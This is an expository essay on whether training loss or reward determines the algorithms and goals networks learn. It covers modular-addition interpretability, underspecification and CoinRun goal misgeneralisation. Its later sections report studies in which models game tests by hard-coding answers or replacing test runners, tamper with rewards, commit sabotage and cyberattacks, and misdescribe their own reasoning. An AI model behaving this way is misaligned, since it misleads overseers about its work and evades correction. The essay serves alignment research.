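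|cos(π(a − b)/p)|

The Pizza's scores contain this factor and the Clock's don't. On a single clock face, four sums with the answer 2 give the correct answer these scores:

| Sum | a − b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 + 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 + 4 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The same is true of 11 and 5, so a Pizza with one circle can't distinguish the two sums, which are 2 and 4 modulo 12. When p is 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and extra circles help with those. One of Zhong and colleagues' networks had circles with frequencies 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 26, the average is only 0.03 from the centre of the first circle, but 0.53 and 0.34 from the centres of the other two.

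### Telling the two apart

Both algorithms give the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues looked at the scores. In the network with fixed attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on a − b, as it would under the Pizza algorithm. When they restricted the network to one circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only its best circle, the network got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. A standard transformer restricted in the same way also made mistakes, but its accuracy did not depend on a − b.

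A second test measured how moving an input slightly changed the score for each answer. In the Pizza, the scores depend only on the average of the two points, so moving the point for a has the same effect as moving the point for b. In the Clock, which multiplies the two, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other is. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the standard transformer. Few psychologists could run a test like this, because it requires changing a representation directly and measuring how strongly the system favours each answer.

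### What decides which algorithm a network learns?

Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer transformers, varying the strength of the attention from zero to its normal level and the width of the network (how many numbers it uses to represent each input) from 32 to 512. Networks with weak attention learned the Pizza and those with strong attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn the Clock. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that extra width improves the ordinary layers more than it improves attention.

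The task and the loss were the same throughout, so knowing them was not enough to predict which algorithm a network would learn. Someone who also knew the architecture could often have predicted it, at least after seeing the results of earlier runs.

Many of the networks fitted neither the Clock nor the Pizza. By a strict criterion, only about 34% of the one-layer transformers with perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles. In transformers with two to four layers, the share was 6% to 12%. Some networks arranged the numbers along a line, and others along a curve in three dimensions. Zhong and colleagues left these for future study, so their comparison covers a minority of the networks they trained.

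In *Beyond Neural Collapse*, Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026) ask why a network should represent answers on a circle. They trained networks on addition modulo 97. Neural collapse, an established theory of classification, predicts that a network with 97 possible answers will represent them as 97 directions, each equally far from all the others, which requires 96 dimensions. Their networks instead put the answers on a circle, which requires two.

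According to their analysis, the loss is slightly lower for the arrangement in 96 dimensions. The networks learn the circle because of weight decay, a penalty on large weights that engineers often add to the loss. As the number of answers grows, the difference in loss stays roughly constant, while the circle's advantage in the penalty grows in proportion to that number. Doubling the number of answers therefore cuts the weight decay needed to make the circle the better solution by about half. Someone who knew only the loss would have predicted the wrong representation. Weight decay plays the same role here as the effort of thinking in resource-rational analysis, except that engineers choose its strength and can look it up.

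Tan and colleagues' theory is limited because it compares the 96-dimensional arrangement with a single circle, while the networks in the earlier studies used several. Chance affects which frequencies a network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes this in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which random starting weights that happen to be well placed come to dominate during training. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that recurrent networks, which have a different architecture from transformers, also use a few frequencies.

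### A dispute about shuffles

Modular addition is one of many tasks that mathematicians call group operations. Another is combining shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders, and two shuffles in a row always have the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to name the equivalent single shuffle. Unlike in addition, the order of the inputs matters.

There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs of shuffles. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) uses 40% of them for training and the other 8,640 for testing. The test contains only new combinations of familiar shuffles, so a network can pass it only by learning the rule for combining them.

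Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve every task in this family in the same way. The network represents each input as a matrix, a square table of numbers. It multiplies the two matrices, and the product is the matrix for the right answer. It then compares this with the matrix for each possible answer c, using the formula

score of c = trace of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹

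Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the procedure is the Clock. For shuffles, the networks mainly used a set of 4 × 4 matrices. With these, the score equals the number of cards that c puts in the right place, minus one. The right answer scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

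In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, two sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores. When they removed the product of the main matrices from the network's activity, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55, worse than guessing. They then examined networks trained on seven groups, with two architectures and four runs of each, and concluded that all used this algorithm.

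However, 50 networks trained on shuffles, differing only in their random starting points, learned different sets of matrices and different numbers of them. Chughtai and colleagues call this "weak universality". The networks share a family of mechanisms, but studying one network does not reveal exactly what another will contain.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with the same architecture and reached a different conclusion. They found neurons that detect simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves card 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves card 1 to some place, and the second moves a card from some place to place 5. Card 1 ends up in place 5 exactly when these two places are the same.

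A neuron can check this by addition. Suppose the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the place where the first shuffle puts card 1 and subtracts the value of the place whose card the second shuffle moves to place 5. If both are place 3, the total is 0 − 0 = 0. If the first is place 3 and the second is place 4, the total is 0 − (−2) = 2. With one neuron for positive totals and another for negative ones, both output zero only if card 1 ends up in place 5. There are 25 such facts, one for each card and place, and together they identify the combined shuffle without any matrix multiplication.

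In an idealised form, the two procedures rank the answers identically. If every active pair of neurons lowers the scores of the answers inconsistent with it, an answer loses one point for each card it puts in the wrong place. The right answer then scores 0 and an answer with two cards swapped scores −2. Each of these scores is the matrix score minus 4, so we can't conclude that a network multiplies matrices just because its scores agree with the matrix formula. Stander and colleagues wrote that it took extensive effort to understand why the two interpretations diverged, even though mathematicians understand the task completely.

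Both teams had described part of the same mechanism, and Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both had missed. The 4 × 4 matrices rearrange five evenly spaced vectors among themselves, as the shuffles rearrange five cards. A neuron measures these vectors along a single direction, so it can take only five values, which explains why Stander and colleagues saw a few separate values like 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.

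They also used a stricter test of an explanation than removing parts of the network. If one knows how a network works, one should be able to prove that it is accurate without trying every input. Their explanation let them prove an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained on shuffles, three times faster than by checking every pair. They couldn't get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The new explanation is clearly better, though it did not yield such a strong guarantee for the other 55%.

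### One abstract algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the shuffle detectors are all versions of one algorithm. They compare it with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about solving a problem through its remainders. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can work out 8 + 6 on the clock by dividing by 3 and by 4:

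- Divided by 3, the inputs leave remainders of 2 and 0, so the answer must leave 2. It is one of 2, 5, 8 and 11.
- Divided by 4, they leave 0 and 2, so the answer must leave 2 again. It is one of 2, 6 and 10.

Only 2 is in both groups.

This method can't work exactly for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate groups instead, made of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles. Modulo 59, the nearest neighbours of 2 on the circle with frequency 17 are 47, 54, 9 and 16. On the circle with frequency 3 they are 21, 41, 22 and 42. A network that knows the answer is near 2 on both circles can conclude that it is 2. (Real neurons respond to much larger groups, most strongly to the numbers in the middle.)

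They also prove how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network with n possible answers has m frequencies, chosen at random, and each contributes equally to the scores, as in the Clock. If

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then with probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every wrong one by more than δm. For n = 113, ρ = 0.95 and δ = 0.1, the right-hand side is

(9.45 + 4.61) / (3.45 − 1) ≈ 5.7

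so six frequencies are enough. If n is ten times as large, eight are enough. McCracken and colleagues report that the transformers of Nanda and colleagues used between three and eight frequencies, which fits well. But the theorem says how many frequencies are sufficient, not how many a network will learn. A network can solve the task with a single frequency, though by a small margin. In a Pizza, moreover, the circles don't contribute equally, since each contribution depends on a − b.

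McCracken and colleagues trained networks with one to four layers under a wide range of settings. Nearly every first-layer neuron's input was close to a simple wave, and replacing the neurons with such waves did not reduce accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which has several divisors, the networks tended to use frequencies that produce exact groups.

Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned arrangement of the inputs are the one clear exception. They use every possible frequency, which would be 56 for n = 113. Adding a layer or a learned arrangement reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

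The shared solution fits better at Marr's algorithmic level than at the computational level, where they place it in an appendix. The computational-level description is that the networks add modulo n. Finding groups that contain the answer and combining them is a way of doing that addition, even if it is described without most of the details.

### Do networks really use the Clock?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, go further and argue that the Clock doesn't occur naturally at all. They trained hundreds of networks on addition modulo 59 and studied all the neurons with the same frequency together. The input to such a neuron in the first layer is roughly

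cos(x + φ) + cos(y + ψ)

where x and y are again the angles of a and b, and φ and ψ are shifts that training has set.

If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, the neurons together carry only two independent numbers, cos x + cos y and sin x + sin y. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's average, and their possible values fill a disc. If the shifts are independent, the neurons carry four numbers, which determine both a and b. The possible values then form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut.

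The shifts were nearly equal both in transformers with fixed attention and in those with ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded the network Zhong and colleagues had published as an example of the Clock. In the group of neurons they examined, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points formed a disc like the Pizza's.

This is good evidence that the contrast between the Clock and the Pizza was too sharp, but it doesn't show that the two kinds of transformer are identical. As groups, they still get very different results on Zhong and colleagues' test, which moves the inputs slightly, although some individual networks overlap. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also report that some neurons in transformers with ordinary attention respond partly to a + b directly, as one would expect from a network that multiplies its inputs. They suggest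 that attention performs a weak version of the multiplication.

A third design, which receives the two inputs side by side without adding them, learned a torus. The researchers count it as using the same kind of representation because a torus can be projected onto a disc, much as a solid object casts a flat shadow. But the projection loses information. With numbers arranged on a clock face, 10 + 4 and 11 + 5 are different points on the torus but the same point on the disc. Unlike a network with the torus, a network with the disc needs other circles to separate such sums.

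### How finely should one tell algorithms apart?

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the same algorithm. For addition modulo 113, one can count in at least three ways:

| Two networks use different algorithms if they differ in | Number of algorithms |
|---|---|
| Whether they combine several circles to narrow down the answer | One, among the networks that researchers have explained |
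| How they combine the two inputs on each circle | At least two, plus mixtures |
| Which six of the 56 frequencies they use | 32,468,436 |

All three counts are legitimate. Insertion sort and merge sort likewise count as one method if the only question is whether a machine sorts by comparing items. Anyone who claims that two networks use the same algorithm therefore has to specify the level of detail. McCracken and colleagues make a related complaint about earlier research, in which "similar" could refer to features, the roles of neurons or the whole procedure.

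The right amount of detail depends on what one wants to predict. The coarsest description is enough to predict that the number of frequencies will grow slowly with the modulus. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong after losing one of its circles requires knowing its frequencies and how it combines the inputs. Repairing the network requires knowing its weights too.

Modular addition gives Cosmides and Tooby's claim some support at the coarsest level, since different architectures learned related solutions. But the claim helps experimenters only if they can list the candidate programs. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their matrix algorithm, and Zhong and colleagues describe the Pizza algorithm as new. A psychologist who had listed the plausible programs for modular addition in 2020 would probably have left out both, and the program that best fit the experimental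 results would then have been wrong.

### How language models add

Small networks trained only on sums may be a poor guide to language models, which learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues studied how several open models, including Llama 3, answer short arithmetic questions. They found many simple rules of thumb rather than a single general procedure. Many neurons each apply one rule, such as responding when one of the numbers falls within a certain range or when the answer would leave a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each of these neurons slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule. No single rule is enough to find the answer, but the right answer usually fits more of the rules than any other answer does.

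Anthropic's researchers reported a similar finding for Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025. They used circuit tracing, which replaces parts of the model with more interpretable ones and follows how these affect one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated roughly how large the sum was. Another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that the last digit was 5. Together these give 95. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, because any ten consecutive numbers include only one that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the ordinary column method of carrying the 1, so its account was poor evidence of the algorithm it had used.

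In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported instead that three medium-sized language models represent numbers on a helix, a circle stretched into a spiral, and add them with a version of the Clock. Their result could be compatible with the other findings. A neuron that responds to remainders after dividing by 10 can be part of a circle with ten positions, and a number's position along the length of the helix can give its rough size. One team may have described individual neurons and the other the pattern they form together, as happened with the shuffles.

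The models also fit McCracken and colleagues' abstract description rather well, since they combine several partial clues until one answer is left. But the description would fit nearly any system that combines weak evidence, including a person solving a crossword, so it rules out few of the procedures a language model might use.

### Can complete access settle the question?

Researchers who study small networks can record every neuron and change any weight, which gives them the equivalent of the physiological evidence that John R. Anderson thought necessary for identifying a representation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether this access is enough to single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough that they could list and check every candidate explanation.

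Several explanations usually passed the tests. More than one part of a network could reproduce its behaviour on its own, and the same part could have more than one interpretation. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network didn't narrow the explanations to one either, because several algorithms could match the same network, and one algorithm could match it in several places.

A tiny invented network shows how this can happen. It receives two bits, a and b, and has to say whether they are different. It has two neurons:

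first = a + b

second = 1 if both bits are 1, and otherwise 0

The network subtracts twice the second hidden unit's output from the first's and answers "different" if the result is more than one half. For the bits 1 and 0 the result is 1 − 0 = 1, and for 1 and 1 it is 2 − 2 = 0.

One can interpret the first neuron as counting the ones, or as indicating only whether there is at least one, so that the difference between the values 1 and 2 has no meaning. The usual test is to replace a neuron's value with the value it had on another input and see whether the answer changes as the interpretation predicts. For this network, both interpretations correctly predict the network's answer after every possible replacement. They differ only about the size of the number behind the answer. When the second neuron has the value 0, that number is 2 if the first neuron has the value 2, and 1 if it has the value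 1. Whether this difference counts against the second interpretation depends on whether one wants to explain the network's answers or the numbers behind them.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Either interpretation is enough for someone who wants to know only what this network will output after a change to one of its neurons.

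## Does the loss settle what a network does, or pursues, outside its training data?

A network that compares two bits can receive only four inputs, so its training data can include all of them. A language model can receive more prompts than anyone could write down, and two networks with the same loss may answer differently on prompts outside the training data.

Suppose a network learns addition from pairs of numbers below 50. It could learn to add, or it could learn to add and then subtract 100 from any total of 100 or more. Both solutions have a loss of zero because no training sum reaches 100, but for 60 + 70 the first gives 130 and the second gives 30. More training on the same pairs wouldn't correct a network that had learned the second solution, since gradient descent responds only to errors on the training data and this network makes none.

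Which solution a network learns then depends on its inductive bias. A network with just two weights is enough to show this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the right answer is always x₁, but in the training data x₁ and x₂ are either both 0 or both 1. Any weights that add up to 1 therefore have a loss of zero. Gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so the difference between them stays as it was at the start:

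| Starting weights | Final weights | Output when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.3 |

The right answer in the last column is 1. The scale of the inputs also affects which weights training finds. If x₂ is 3 whenever x₁ is 1, the second weight grows three times as fast as the first. If both weights start at zero, they end at 0.1 and 0.3, so the network relies mainly on the larger input, and its output is only 0.1 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. If the training data also include examples of that kind, however rare, only the weights 1 and 0 give a loss of zero.

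### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked for such differences in a real language model, BERT. They trained 100 copies to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same BERT weights and saw the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier that turned BERT's output into an answer. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

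A second test, called HANS, contains sentence pairs that a model gets wrong if it relies on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as implying any other sentence made from its words. But "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Chance didn't decide everything, however. When the first sentence was passive, as in "the student was stopped by the doctor", no copy scored above 4%. When the shortcut gave the right answer, all the copies did well. Scores varied dramatically in only one of the six main categories of sentence. HANS was also built around guesses, made in advance, about which shortcuts such models would learn, so someone who knew the models' biases could have predicted much of what the copies did.

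Later research suggests that the copies had learned two distinct kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found in 2022 that the copies that used grammar and those that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins, which are regions of low loss surrounded by higher loss. Small downhill steps don't lead from one basin to another.

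Some differences between runs reflect only which examples happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 training runs of the standard BERT on another task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, but most of this was due to the choice of test examples. The estimated standard deviation on unlimited test data was 0.21 points. For a larger version of BERT, that estimate was 2.08 points, so some models do vary even on data like those they trained on.

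### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on new data from the same source. This is a form of underdetermination. They retrained production-grade systems with different random seeds and gave them "stress tests", such as altering images or scoring performance separately for different groups of people. Models with equally good standard scores behaved differently on the stress tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

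They distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. For example, Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on the surgical ink that doctors put around suspicious spots. The ink reflected the doctors' judgement, so a network that used it could achieve a lower loss than one that ignored it. In an underspecified case, a model without the defect would score just as well, but nothing in the training procedure favours it.

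D'Amour and colleagues treat variation between seeds as the mark of underspecification. If runs with the same loss behave differently, the loss didn't determine their behaviour. But similar behaviour across runs doesn't show that the loss determined it, because the runs may behave alike due to a shared inductive bias, as in a well-known experiment on the goals that networks learn.

### The coin at the end of the level

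In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward only for reaching a coin. The game generates many different levels, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Aiming for the end therefore earned the same reward as aiming for the coin.

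The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Agents trained with different seeds did the same. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent remains capable in a changed environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue something else.

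This failure can be hard to see from scores alone. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59% of levels, which would look like a partial success without a baseline for comparison. The baseline agent, used to measure how often a player gets the coin in passing, got it in 55.5%. The trained agent went past the coin and kept moving right.

Even a little variety in training improved the result greatly. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents became much more likely to go for it. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it about 55% of the time, ignoring it in 2% of levels reduces the total reward by less than 1%. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of each level was also enough for agents to find the coin wherever it was.

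Other tasks needed more variety in training. In a maze where cheese was always in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner. When Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, agents that had learned to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, 89% of the time in one count. Nothing in the reward favoured colour over shape, so this preference came from the agents' inductive bias.

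It is less clear that the CoinRun agent had a goal in any stronger sense. It consisted of an "actor", which chose the moves, and a "critic", which estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not there was a coin. When the researchers made the wall passable, the actor went straight through the wall all 114 times it got there, leaving the area where the critic's estimates were highest. "Go to the end" therefore describes the agent's behaviour in the original levels well, but it doesn't identify a single representation of a goal inside the network.

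### The same answers under a different instruction

Researchers can train a language model on the same answers while changing what the prompt asks for. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then used Spanish and capitals for other questions too. But when they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts and left it out of the test prompts, the model answered in English, still often in capitals. When they instead added an instruction about capitals during training, the model still answered in Spanish but no longer used capitals.

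The instruction changes the training data because it is part of the input. If it appears in every training prompt, "always answer in Spanish" and "answer in Spanish when told to" have the same loss, and prompts without the instruction lie outside the data. GPT-4.1 already follows such instructions, so answering in Spanish when told to requires hardly any change to the model.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the Spanish less surprising. If a model assigns probability p to a Spanish answer, gradient descent pushes up the log odds of Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the instruction reduces 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, which makes the push about twenty times weaker.

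The method also works on less obvious side effects. Betley and colleagues had found that models trained to write insecure computer code may become misaligned in unrelated conversations, for example by promoting anti-human views. This is called emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced it by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts, and the models still learned to write insecure code. The same line also reduced the misalignment caused by a dataset of harmless but odd tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Hardly anyone would have predicted from the loss that such a dataset could cause misalignment.

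A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), concerns reward hacking, earning a reward through a trick without doing the intended task. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2, only on programs that passed the one visible test by hard-coding its answer. They tried four prompts that asked for such programs, and with two of them the trained model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training.

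In four of the five cases examined, prompts that elicited more of the bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The exception was Qwen 2. None of the prompts made it hack before training, yet they still worked, so the initial surprise can't be the whole explanation. In another experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct", a difference nobody could have derived from the loss.

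Inoculation also leaves the model able to produce the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) used an invented word in the training prompts to mark the setting in which the model misbehaved. On tests unlike the training data, the model's misalignment score was 0.17 with an ordinary prompt, 0.37 with a cue about quarantine, 0.33 with one about a simulation, and 0.27 with one about a sandbox. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts bring back a suppressed behaviour more strongly when they put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had during training, though this evidence is correlational.

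### When training rewards cheating

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in reinforcement learning, whose design Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) describe in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic told a model about several hacks, either in its prompt or through invented documents, then trained it on real coding environments where the hacks earned rewards. Models that learned to hack also misbehaved in unrelated tests.

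Yudelson and Ivanov report in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that the misbehaviour in Anthropic's study included sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Anthropic found three remedies: preventing the hacks, adding varied safety training, and using inoculation prompting, in which the prompt permits hacks and training can still reward them.

Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the study with open models. The models consistently learned to hack, but the wider misalignment varied. They trained one 7-billion-parameter Olmo model twice, with different seeds. In a test of whether it would frame a colleague, one version misbehaved 65% of the time and the other 39%. Inoculation gave no clear benefit, and on two of the tests misalignment was highest with inoculating prompts. In two of the four models, the invented documents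 alone had raised misalignment before any reinforcement, so the rewarded hacks weren't always the only cause.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 on more varied coding environments without telling them about the hacks. Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, and it sometimes replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Yet neither model became more misaligned on Anthropic's six tests. Rewarding hacks under a prompt that described them as evil and prohibited them didn't cause wider misalignment either. Training on examples of insecure code did make both models misaligned, which shows that they could become so.

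Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026) describes a large model trained on 80 hackable environments. The model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in simulated tests and tampered with its reward, but it appeared aligned when there was no clear grader and no rewarded way to misbehave.

All four studies rewarded cheating on tasks, but what the models learned ranged from a collection of tricks to broad misalignment. The studies used different models, environments and training methods, so their results don't show which difference mattered most.

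### Predicting the goal from the reward

One can conclude from this evidence that knowing the reward tells us little about the goal a network will learn. One can also conclude that it tells us a good deal once we know the network's inductive biases. A simplified version of the formula that Wurgaft and colleagues used for memorising and generalising shows how the two conclusions are related:

log odds of goal A over goal B = (initial bias towards A) + N × (A's advantage in reward)

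Here N is the amount of training. In the original CoinRun levels, neither goal had an advantage, so the second term was zero however long the training lasted, and the bias decided the outcome. With the coin moved in 2% of levels, the advantage was small but grew with N. (This treats training as a contest between ready-made goals, which is at best an approximation.)

The case for prediction is strongest where the same bias recurs. Anyone who had seen one CoinRun agent run past the coin could have predicted that the next would too. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes a more general bias for language models. On this account, a model learns from its pretraining text to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

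This could explain why the framing of insecure code matters. Suppose 1% of the assistants a model can simulate are malicious, and these write insecure code without being asked half the time, while the others do so 1% of the time. After one such example, the malicious share should rise to about a third:

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

If the prompt asks for insecure code and every assistant would comply, the example is no evidence of malice and the share stays at 1%. By the same reasoning, a model that hacks after a prompt that describes hacking as evil should seem very likely to be malicious, but Yudelson and Ivanov found no such effect. Their best guess is that their models learned specific tricks rather than a general character. The theory is useful, but applying it requires knowing in advance whether training will change the character or only add a skill.

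Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (December 2025) starts from selection instead, predicting that AI systems will have motives whose resulting behaviour causes training to select those motives. Like a task analysis, this rules out some motives, because they would have lost too much reward, but leaves several others possible. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, acknowledges that motives with nearly identical effects in training can lead to radically different outcomes later. It adds that the model leaves out how an AI system's motives might change when the system reflects on them.

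Other researchers try to infer objectives from a record of training. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, compare versions of a model saved at successive stages of training. Their program finds answers whose rewards are poorly explained by the objectives it has found so far, proposes another objective in plain language, and repeats. The lists accounted for more than 90% of the reward's behaviour, and in one case showed that the reward favoured greater willingness to discuss illegal acts. This method can show developers what they are actually rewarding, but not which of two equally rewarded goals a model has learned, since a perfect account of CoinRun's reward would fit both goals. *From personas to intentions* therefore calls for evidence that distinguishes rival motives in rare and unfamiliar situations.

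### The comparison with evolution

Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with humans, who care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. In both cases, an outer criterion (fitness for humans, reward for agents) shapes an inner mechanism, and then the environment changes. A taste for rich food was correlated with survival when food was scarce, just as moving right was correlated with getting the coin.

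In both cases the substitute goal may also be easier to learn. Food gives feedback several times a day, while the number of one's grandchildren does not. Langosco and colleagues cite 2010 work by Singh and colleagues, which found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward if they train on a substitute. A learned substitute can therefore be a good solution in the environment that produced it.

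But the comparison is a weaker guide to which goals a network will learn. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so selection could not favour people who wanted to maximise it. The CoinRun agents could see the coin in every level, and language models have read about rewards and graders. A model could therefore learn to pursue reward itself, as Anthropic's reward seeker apparently did, and the human case gives little reason to expect otherwise.

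Natural selection changes genes, which build a brain that keeps learning throughout life, whereas gradient descent changes the network's weights directly. In this respect, training resembles learning within a lifetime as much as it resembles evolution, and a person's adult motives come from both evolution and learning.

Finally, natural selection can't prepare a species for an environment that hasn't arrived yet, whereas engineers who realize the coin might move can move it in 2% of the levels before they release the agent.
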